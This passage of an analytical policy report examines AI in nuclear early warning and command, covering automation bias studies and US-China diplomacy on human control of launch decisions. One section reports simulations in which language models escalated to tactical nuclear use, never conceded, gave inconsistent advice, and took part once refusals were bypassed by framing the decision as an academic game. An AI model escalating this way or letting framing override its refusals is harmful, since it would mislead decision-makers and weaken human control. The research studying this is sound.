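The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report on China's military that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an early-warning counterstrike, which it described as similar to launch on warning. It expected China to keep refining and practising this for the rest of the decade (California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*). The Pentagon also believed China had loaded more than 100 silos with DF-31-class missiles, "very likely intended to support" such a counterstrike (Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025)).

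The report also contained new details about warning speed, which Andrew Erickson (2025) summarised. China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably spot incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away.

Independent analysts are more cautious about what China intends. Kristensen and colleagues think it could want the same equipment only to protect its forces from a surprise attack. A missile in a silo also need not carry a warhead. If China still stores most of its warheads separately, it could launch few of those missiles within half an hour of a warning. The evidence for faster detection is therefore stronger than the evidence that Chinese leaders have decided to launch on warning.

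### An example with times

Suppose China has adopted launch on warning, and its satellites report a missile rising from the United States. The timeline below uses the reported Chinese detection times and a flight time of 30 minutes. The other figures are invented.

| Minutes after the apparent launch | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A satellite detects the missile | Reported |
| 4 | The alert reaches a command centre | Reported |
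| 8 | AI software combines the satellite data with intelligence reports and assesses an attack with 99.99 per cent confidence | Invented |
| 12 | The leader joins the call and hears the assessment | Invented |
| 20 | Ground radar could first confirm or contradict the warning | Rough estimate |
| 22 | Last moment for an order, if crews need eight minutes to authenticate it and launch | Invented |
| 30 | The warhead would land | Assumed |

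The leader has ten minutes, slightly more than some analysts think an American president would have. For the first eight, all the evidence of an attack comes from satellites and the software that interprets their data. That leaves about two minutes to act on what the radar shows. This estimate assumes that the radar detects a warhead 4,000 kilometres away, travelling at seven kilometres a second, less than ten minutes before impact.

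A missile from a submarine might take only 15 minutes. With the same delays, the order would have to go out in minute seven, five minutes before the leader joined the call. To launch on warning even then, a government would have to shorten the steps before the leader's decision. Software could save time there, but using it to replace the officers who check the warning would remove the people most likely to notice a mistake.

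### Why an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms

Even when a warning comes with 99.99 per cent confidence, whether the leader should believe it depends on how often real attacks happen, which statisticians call the base rate.

Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests and odd reflections, and wrongly reports one in every 10,000 as an attack. Suppose also that it detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks, and that one real attack happens per century. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any country's system.

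Over a century the system examines a million harmless events and raises 100 false alarms. It also almost certainly detects the one real attack. Although the system classifies 99.99 per cent of events correctly, the probability that any given alarm is real is 0.999 / (0.999 + 100), or about 1 per cent.

The figure on the leader's screen could still have been calculated correctly. If engineers tested the software on a set of events in which half were simulated attacks, about 99.99 per cent of its alarms in the test would be correct. The detector is the same in the real world, but attacks are far rarer there than in the test. A leader who sees only the figure cannot tell whether it describes the test or the real world.

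If a crisis raised the share of suspicious events that are real attacks to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same detector would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. Judging how far a crisis has raised the risk requires political knowledge, such as whether the other government has been negotiating or preparing for war. Crises can also produce more harmless events that look suspicious, for example when the other side moves its forces to protect them.

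A second sensor can help a great deal. If radar wrongly confirmed one in 100 of the false alarms, one false alarm per century would pass both checks, along with the one real attack. The chance that a confirmed alarm was real would rise from 1 to about 50 per cent. This works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Comparing them would not have exposed an error like the one caused by the 1979 training tape, which could imitate data from every sensor at once.

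The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 shows how human judgment can help. Stanislav Petrov doubted the satellite warning because he knew enough about American strategy to expect a far larger attack. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, not to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 formula covers the assessment of warnings, but the Lima sentence does not.

Petrov's case alone does not show that people usually catch such mistakes. He could have reasoned the same way during a real but limited attack and been wrong, and another officer might have trusted the satellites.

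### How people use advice from machines

Critics of the Lima sentence often assume that a human would defer to the computer. The tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies is called automation bias. Some of the best evidence on it in military settings comes from a test in which people identified aircraft.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. An adviser then usually offered an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

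People with a little knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers most often after receiving the AI's input. The estimated rate was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds. These figures include switches to the correct answer, so they measure the AI's influence rather than how often people made mistakes.

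In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

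The cadets also responded more to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that training can reduce automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets had done better in the practice rounds and took the test three years after the public did. They were also identifying aircraft in a survey, with no lives at stake. A general judging a missile warning would have more experience than the cadets but would be under far more pressure.

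People can also trust machines too little. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though this figure probably overstates distrust because some participants may have felt sure of their first answer. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information. The opposite happened in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn say errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

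Nuclear warning systems may encourage more overtrust than the aircraft experiments did. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A warning system that has worked well for years could therefore be especially persuasive when it makes a mistake. The aircraft experiments also did not test for errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. Such an error could cause a leader to miss a real attack.

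### From conventional war to nuclear war

AI could contribute to nuclear use without producing a missile warning. The US military plans to connect its conventional forces through a common command network that uses AI to analyse data and speed up commanders' decisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the Pentagon's five priorities for the project is to integrate it with nuclear command and control.

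The Arms Control Association describes how AI could contribute to nuclear escalation early in a war between two nuclear powers. One side plans limited strikes on the other's conventional forces. Military staff would normally check whether any target also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, because hitting it could look like the start of a nuclear attack. AI software could compare more options in less time. But if it had been trained on incomplete data, it might give too little weight to this danger and recommend striking a command centre that also controls nuclear weapons. If the weapons were also partly autonomous, each group of officers might assume that another had checked the risk.

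Lin gives a similar example, in which an AI system authorized to carry out conventional attacks destroys satellites that support both conventional and nuclear forces. AI would have increased the danger without being part of any nuclear command system.

The Arms Control Association also worries that swarms of drones, combined with software that analyses radar and satellite data, could make mobile missile launchers much easier to find. A country that depended on these launchers for retaliation might respond by putting more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning. China fits this description, since it has promised never to strike first and relies partly on mobile missiles. American AI for conventional war could therefore give China a reason to adopt a launch-on-warning posture, which makes a false warning so dangerous.

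Armies already use AI for conventional targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, American commanders in the war against Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. This shows how quickly such tools can enter a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test whether the tools would lead to nuclear escalation.

### Language models in simulated crises

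Researchers have also tested how language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in invented nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention, which could be false, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

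The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent could not see that the escalation was accidental.

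GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The difference matters for nuclear warning, where time is always short. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A real leader would have to weigh such a gain against the loss of cities. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He also expected newer models, which might behave differently, to replace these three soon.

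A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The models answered each version of a question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, they could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent.

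The two results are not directly comparable because Payne counted any nuclear use during a long game against an opponent, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to separate questions. Repeated moves give a crisis more chances to escalate, and only the game rewarded aggression with territory.

The larger study's most relevant finding for decision support is that the models' advice was inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different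 nuclear policies and some of the variation could be appropriate.

The wording and language of a prompt can also change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move in a conflict in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as an academic game. A model that refuses in one test may therefore not refuse in another.

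These studies show that some general-purpose models would be unreliable advisers in a crisis, but they cannot show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. None of them tested a real command system, and there is no public evidence that either country uses such a model to advise on nuclear launches. Software that decides whether a radar track is a missile also does a different job from a chatbot that recommends a response. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether people would have been more consistent. They recommend separate tests for any system in use, because its instructions, documents and tools could change its behaviour.

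### What defenders of the sentence can answer

The statement does not cover the danger of a misleading warning. One defence is that Biden could not have obtained broader wording, which is plausible because China had declined to support the broader Seoul text two months earlier. That defends the negotiators, but it does not answer the criticism of the statement itself.

Another objection is that AI might reduce the danger. Lin argues that it could help officers resolve conflicting signals faster. In the calculation above, if a system misread one harmless event in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, false alarms would fall from 100 per century to ten. A government that promised to keep AI out of its warning systems would give up that improvement.

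It is hard to know whether a new attack-warning system is reliable. Engineers can test for false alarms using the many harmless events that happen in peacetime, but they have no data from a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train and test the software partly on simulations. The Arms Control Association warns that the software could learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack. An enemy might also secretly tamper with the training data.

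Lin suggests that AI is less risky when people have time to review its output and can compare it with a clear correct answer. Identifying a rocket's heat signature meets the second condition better than judging an enemy's intentions does. This supports using AI to detect missiles while leaving the assessment of an attack mainly to people, though detection errors would still be dangerous because people would have little time to catch them.

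Defenders can also say that a broader pledge would be impossible to define. Even the 2022 formula lets each government decide which actions are "critical". A promise of "meaningful" human control would have the same problem, since officials could disagree about how much a leader must understand. Lin thinks such words are useful even without an exact definition, because they make governments consider what the human is supposed to do.

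Governments could also avoid the problem by agreeing on a procedure. The Arms Control Association proposes keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, and requiring a person to carry information from one to the other. This would allow AI in early warning without requiring a definition of human control. Neither country could easily verify that the other had done it, but that is also true of the Lima promise.

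Requiring human control would not be enough if the person simply relayed every alarm. That person would need time to look for evidence outside the system, knowledge of how often the system had been wrong, and permission to disagree with it. Time would be the hardest to provide under a policy of launching on warning.

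## Whether China's diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons changed

In November 2023, China and the United States could not agree on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but they agreed on one a year later in Lima. Chinese leaders had therefore become willing to make the statement jointly with an American president. Evidence of whether China's own policy also changed has to come from occasions when the United States was not asking for such a statement.

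Chinese officials could show a change by repeating the statement without the United States present, or by signing or voting for a multilateral text that includes it. They could also explain it in published doctrine, for example by describing who must approve a launch, or raise it with other nuclear states, above all Russia.

Beijing would give up almost nothing by repeating the sentence, so repetition alone would be weak evidence of a new policy. An omission can be stronger evidence against one, at least in a document about exactly this subject, because a government that had adopted the principle could easily have added a line. An explanation in doctrine would be the strongest evidence of a new policy, since China would have to disclose something about a command system that it keeps secret.

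Chinese diplomats often call for human control of "relevant weapons systems", a phrase that may or may not include nuclear weapons. The Lima statement names nuclear weapons but covers only the decision to use them. A document that contains only the general phrase therefore does not repeat the Lima commitment, even though the phrase covers whole weapons systems.

### The record before Lima

China's 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted by Lonergan, lists dangers including miscalculation, "escalation of conflicts" and damage to "global strategic balance and stability." Diplomats mostly use "strategic stability" for the balance between nuclear forces, so the Chinese drafters probably had nuclear weapons in mind. But the passage doesn't cover who should decide on nuclear use. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative added an appeal for a "prudent and responsible" approach to military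 AI, which Chinese officials later repeated in their account of the Lima meeting.

Beijing was already interested in rules for AI. Lawfare reports that before the Woodside summit, a specialist at the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told reporters that China had signalled that it was willing to discuss them. This willingness did not extend to the sentence on nuclear command that Washington wanted.

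In March 2024, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, made only a general call for human control of "relevant weapon systems". In May, Paul Dean publicly invited China to match the American, British and French promise, but China issued no statement in response. In June, a White House official reportedly said that China did not agree.

In July, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on access to AI, with American support. Like an earlier American resolution, it dealt with civilian AI. Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, told reporters that governments needed to "reduce the dangers and the risks" of the technology and that its military side was very important, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu mentioned the Geneva negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, as an example of China's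 work on the subject.

In September, two months before Lima, China was among nearly 100 countries at the summit but refused to endorse the Seoul Blueprint. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment, Fortune reported. The Blueprint was not binding and set no penalty for violations, so fear of legal consequences is a poor explanation for the refusal. Relations with Moscow may have mattered more. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it, and by signing, China would have joined a group that had shut out its partner.

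Between Seoul and Lima, the wording became narrower, a bilateral meeting replaced a large summit, and China was dealing directly with the American president. Any of these changes could explain why China agreed in November to a principle it had not endorsed in September, but the two events alone are not enough to tell which one does.

### The white paper of November 2025

A year after Lima, China's State Council Information Office set out the country's whole arms control policy in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). China counts only two white papers on arms control since 1995. The paper has sections on nuclear arms control and military uses of AI, but neither includes the Lima sentence, which would have fitted in either.

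The paper omits the Lima statement but includes the June 1998 declaration in which China and the United States promised not to target their nuclear weapons at each other. It also cites the January 2022 statement by the leaders of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that a nuclear war must never be fought, and credits China with promoting it. The paper lists the missile-launch notification that China gave in September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting. The omission is therefore not explained by a wish to avoid agreements with Washington or by the Lima statement being too recent.

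The white paper's section on military AI uses the older, general formula that human beings should take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all "relevant weapons systems" should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That purpose, which differs from the Lima sentence's, would not clearly rule out an automatic retaliation system that the Central Military Commission had switched on in advance, because its launches would arguably be authorised. The Lima sentence gives critics a better argument against such a system.

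The white paper also repeats the appeal to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way, which China had been making since before the Lima meeting. In November 2024, the Chinese spokesperson's overview had included both this appeal and the new nuclear principle in one sentence. The white paper, published a year later, omits the nuclear principle.

The paper says a little more about doctrine. It describes the command of China's nuclear forces as "highly centralized" under a "streamlined and efficient process", with units following the orders of the Central Military Commission. This implies that people give the order, but the paper does not explain how they would check a warning, how many of them must agree, or whether software may recommend a response.

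China also writes that it is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control" and its "rapid response". AI could be useful in all of these, but the paper does not mention human control there. It claims that "strict laws and regulations and reliable technical means" prevent unauthorised or accidental launches, but it connects these safeguards with training and the storage and transport of weapons.

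The paper's political tone may help explain the omission. Throughout, China accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking strategic superiority and weakening arms control. It also rejects the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for nuclear risk reduction, and argues that no risk-reduction measure suits every nuclear state. Officials making these arguments may not have wanted to draw attention to a risk-reduction principle that Washington had proposed.

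The paper omits the Lima sentence, but it doesn't withdraw or contradict it. Still, China's State Council Information Office was presenting the country's positions on both nuclear weapons and military AI, and it didn't have to agree on the wording with American negotiators. If the sentence had become a standard part of Chinese policy, it should have appeared in the paper.

### Treaty meetings, Russia and the five nuclear powers

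China's description of its command system changed little in the following months. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in April 2026, China again called the system "highly centralized" and again referred to orders from the Central Military Commission. Russia went slightly further in its report to the same conference, writing that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs.

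After the Lima meeting, China wrote a paper on military AI for the United Nations in response to a General Assembly resolution of December 2024. In the paper, China again used the general wording about "relevant weapons systems".

China had found it easier to agree with Russia on nuclear war in general. Michael Sheridan, writing for CEPA, credits Beijing with making sure that a joint communiqué of May 2024 repeated the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That principle does not address whether a machine may start a nuclear war.

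China could also have raised human control in the P5 process, the regular talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It coordinated the process from August 2024 to August 2025, and the Lima meeting took place in the fourth month of that term. According to the white paper, China used the year to promote "strategic mutual trust" and communication about nuclear policies.

The P5 would have been a suitable place to work on definitions. China had already led the group in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, which it hopes will prevent misunderstandings. "Human control" would be an obvious entry for a third edition. The white paper's account of China's year as coordinator does not mention AI, although the five governments could have discussed it privately. But at the UN in the autumn of 2025, China voted differently from the other four on AI in nuclear command.

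### The UN vote on AI in nuclear command

In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments about a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resulting resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

Mexico's draft avoided several objections China might have had to the Seoul text. China wants the UN to lead on rules for new military technologies and has criticized codes of conduct written by "certain country blocs". Mexico has no nuclear weapons, and its draft created no new body. The United States opposed the draft, so a Chinese vote in favour would not have looked like support for an American initiative.

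The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the two governments' affirmation at Lima, which it quotes as "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and urges "other similar explicit declarations". The quotation omits the words "the need to", so the two governments seem to have promised to keep control, which is slightly more than they did. The next paragraph credits France and Britain with the broader promise about informing and executing decisions, but does not name the United States, which made that promise with them in 2022.

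The resolution is much broader than the Lima sentence. The Assembly called for "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. On a natural reading, this covers warning, assessment and the transmission of orders as well as the decision itself. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they put those policies into practice, as far as national security allows.

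The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December, four days after China published its white paper, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

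The Assembly voted on two other resolutions about military AI on the same day.

| Resolution, 1 December 2025 | For–against–abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Almost certainly for | Against | Against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |

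China appears to have voted for the second resolution, since it was not among the states that opposed it or abstained, and it took part in other votes at the same meeting. That resolution mainly set up informal exchanges in Geneva. The one on autonomous weapons encouraged governments to finish drafting elements of a possible international agreement, with a view to negotiations. China thus seems to have supported general discussion of military AI but abstained when a text pointed towards specific limits, and the nuclear resolution fits this pattern.

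#### What the abstention suggests

China votes against nuclear resolutions when it objects strongly enough, so its abstention on AI in nuclear command was a comparatively mild response. On the same day, it was one of five states to vote against a Japanese-led resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. It had told the First Committee that this draft was unbalanced and politicised, and that some countries were trying to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

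The procedure suggests the same thing. The committee can adopt a draft by consensus if no state requests a vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on Mexico's draft. China is not listed, although it did request votes on Japan's draft. China may have been willing to let Mexico's draft pass, or it may have known that other states would request a vote.

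Two paragraphs went to separate votes, one on the technical flaws of AI and the other on the decision to return to the subject at the 2026 session. The paragraph about Lima did not, so it seems to have been one of the less controversial parts of the text. Australia, which voted in favour, told the committee that the resolution supported the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States.

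Reaching Critical Will names China among the delegations that explained their votes on the draft, but its list does not summarise the explanations. The abstention alone does not show which part China objected to, because a government could accept the Lima principle and still abstain. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India told the committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", but abstained because it thought some of the concepts lacked a common interpretation and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between the risks and benefits of AI.

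Russia's explanation was harsher. Its delegate argued that governments should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability in general, and mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. He called the initiative premature because countries had not agreed on what AI or "human control" meant, and said any declaration in this field would be speculative without such definitions. This objection would also apply to the Lima sentence, which defines neither term. Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, so China was willing to differ from Moscow in public, at least to that extent.

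The United States voted against a resolution that quoted its own statement with China, and explained its vote jointly with Britain and France. It had separately objected that the broader resolution on military AI could lead towards "a global governance regime", the Arms Control Association reports. On this vote, therefore, China was closer to accepting the Lima wording in a multilateral text than the United States, which had proposed that wording. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that they had still not supported it.

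The UN vote also helps to explain China's refusal in Seoul. China prefers the UN as a forum, and the sponsor was neither the United States nor a member of a Western military alliance, but China still did not vote for the text. Dislike of Western-led rule-making therefore cannot fully explain its caution. The Seoul and UN texts both covered much more of the command system than the Lima sentence does, and the UN text also included a call for published policies. China probably objects to the breadth, the disclosure, or both. It may also have wanted to avoid being the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to vote in favour.

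### Three readings

#### A real shift

The case for a real shift rests on the sequence of events. China would not agree to a sentence about nuclear weapons at Woodside, reportedly rejected the American position in June 2024, and declined to endorse the Seoul text in September. It then accepted the principle of human control in November. A year later, China abstained on a much more demanding resolution that the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states opposed.

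Sheridan offers a motive, arguing in CEPA that Russian nuclear threats had alarmed Beijing. He notes that Xi responded in late 2022 when Biden asked him to warn Vladimir Putin against using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. That alarm would explain why China wanted to discuss nuclear danger with Washington. It explains a sentence about human control less well, because the danger in Ukraine was that a human leader would decide to use a nuclear weapon.

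The white paper is the main evidence against this reading. If Chinese leaders had adopted a new principle for nuclear command, their officials probably wouldn't have left it out of a rare and detailed account of nuclear policy that includes a bilateral promise from 1998. China's abstention at the UN is compatible with a small shift, but we don't know how it would have voted on a similar resolution before Lima.

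#### A one-off concession to Biden

On the second reading, Beijing gave Biden a modest success at his last meeting with Xi and then did not pursue the matter. The white paper fits this reading well. The call about Ukraine suggests that Xi had earlier been willing to help Biden personally on a nuclear question. A short sentence in an unsigned readout was also easy to grant.

But it is unclear what China would have gained from pleasing a president with nine weeks left in office. Washington had already ruled out bargaining over its technology restrictions in the AI talks. Beijing may have wanted to end the Biden years calmly, or to show the incoming administration that cooperation was possible. If the statement was purely a concession to Biden, it should also have been easier for China to abandon after he left. China instead let the UN's reference to the Lima statement stand, and when Xi met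 Trump in September 2026, the Chinese readout included a more general line that AI must remain under human control.

#### An existing view, stated for the first time

China may always have assumed that people would decide on nuclear use, and only made this explicit in Lima. After the Woodside summit, Lawfare noted that China might have resisted the American proposal even while thinking it a good idea to keep autonomy out of nuclear command. Beijing's centralised command and the similarity of its general statements before and after Lima support this reading. Sheridan notes that in an October 2024 report on rivals' nuclear forces, the US Defense Intelligence Agency did not mention AI in the pages on China's deterrent. The report therefore gives no sign that China was moving towards automation, but this is weak evidence because an unclassified report could leave out a secret programme.

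If Chinese leaders already agreed with the principle, it is unclear why they didn't accept it at Woodside a year earlier. Distrust of Washington and friction with Moscow could explain the delay, even if China had no disagreement about who should launch nuclear weapons. Still, "relevant weapons systems" is vague enough that China could have used the phrase for years without having settled its view on nuclear command.

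#### Which reading fits best

The second and third readings are more convincing together than either is alone. China probably already held the view, and its concession was to apply it explicitly to nuclear weapons, jointly with the United States. This would explain why Beijing took so long to agree to a sentence that required little change in its position, why it later returned to its general formula, and why it neither disowned the sentence nor supported a broader version at the UN.

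China's diplomacy may have shifted slightly. Before Lima, China had not publicly joined the United States in stating a principle on AI and nuclear weapons. Other governments can now quote the Lima statement back to China, as Mexico did. But the white paper and the UN vote give little support to the idea that China adopted a new policy on nuclear command. A Chinese vote for a later version of Mexico's resolution would be stronger evidence, as would a published account of who must check a warning and approve a launch.

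## What officials did with it after January 2025

When Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, neither government had publicly assigned anyone to follow up on the Lima statement. Trump and Xi have met four times since then and have agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an emergency channel for AI. But most of the record is statements by the leaders. There is much less evidence of officials defining or applying what the leaders agreed, and that evidence concerns AI in general, not nuclear command.

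| Date | Leaders | Officials below them |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October | No formal talks devoted to AI |
| May 2026 | In Beijing, they agreed to resume official AI talks | Preparations over the summer |
| September 2026, before the Washington summit | – | Trade negotiators held a "first dialogue" on AI |
| 23–25 September 2026 | In Washington, they agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Next session due in November |
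| 19 November 2026 | In Shenzhen, they discussed AI "guardrails" and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military operations | Unclear whether the November session took place |
| 19 November 2026 | With Vladimir Putin, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks | No date |

### A year without formal AI talks

The best evidence about 2025 is a Reuters report from 4 September 2026 that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI risks in the middle of that month. According to a summary of the story on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, the meeting, if it went ahead, would be their first formal one devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. Officials may have mentioned AI in other meetings during 2025, but the dialogue that began in Geneva in 2024 had stopped.

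The nuclear channel seems to have been just as inactive. China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024, and in May 2026 Chatham House was still recommending a first step towards a dialogue on strategic stability. China and the United States also met in the P5 process, but China's account of its year as coordinator, which ended in August 2025, does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China's readout listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious disease among the fields with good prospects for cooperation. Shortly before the meeting, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Neither government reported that the leaders had connected AI with nuclear weapons or repeated the Lima sentence.

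### From Beijing to a trade negotiation

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official AI talks and to build what China calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi has used "strategic stability" much more broadly than nuclear specialists, to whom it suggests the balance between nuclear forces. He later explained it as a relationship with cooperation at its centre, limited competition, manageable differences and the prospect of peace, according to Xinhua's Chinese readout of the September talks. Officials could work on such a relationship without discussing nuclear weapons.

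Trump said after the Beijing meeting that he and Xi had discussed nuclear arms. If so, the discussion had produced no negotiations by November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that since his first term, Trump had wanted a treaty with China and Russia to reduce nuclear weapons. China has consistently refused, because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

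Press reports in July referred to a first official AI dialogue under Trump, but in September Reuters still described such a meeting as planned, so any contact in July was probably preparatory or part of wider talks. When a reporter asked on 7 September about talks in the coming weeks, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

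The talks took place later that month as part of a trade negotiation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

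On 21 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the delegations had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. Three days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials had already spent a day on AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The spokesperson also listed tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment among the subjects discussed, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

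This is the clearest working-level contact on AI since Biden left office. Including AI in the trade talks helps because those talks are frequent and their leaders have direct access to both presidents. But trade officials do not run early-warning systems or write launch procedures. The AI dialogue also now depends on a trade relationship that could deteriorate. The two countries' tariff truce expires in January 2027 unless they extend it.

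### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI and not guard against each other. He said they could continue their dialogue, discuss AI's risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse. He added that humans must keep control of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

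Lonergan thinks what Xi said about human control in Washington in September echoes the Lima statement. The two use the same phrase, but the Lima statement applied it to the decision to use nuclear weapons, whatever technology might otherwise make that decision. Xi applied it to AI in general, which includes chatbots and factory robots as well as weapons. His statement does not establish that a person must decide on a nuclear launch, although that would be a reasonable inference.

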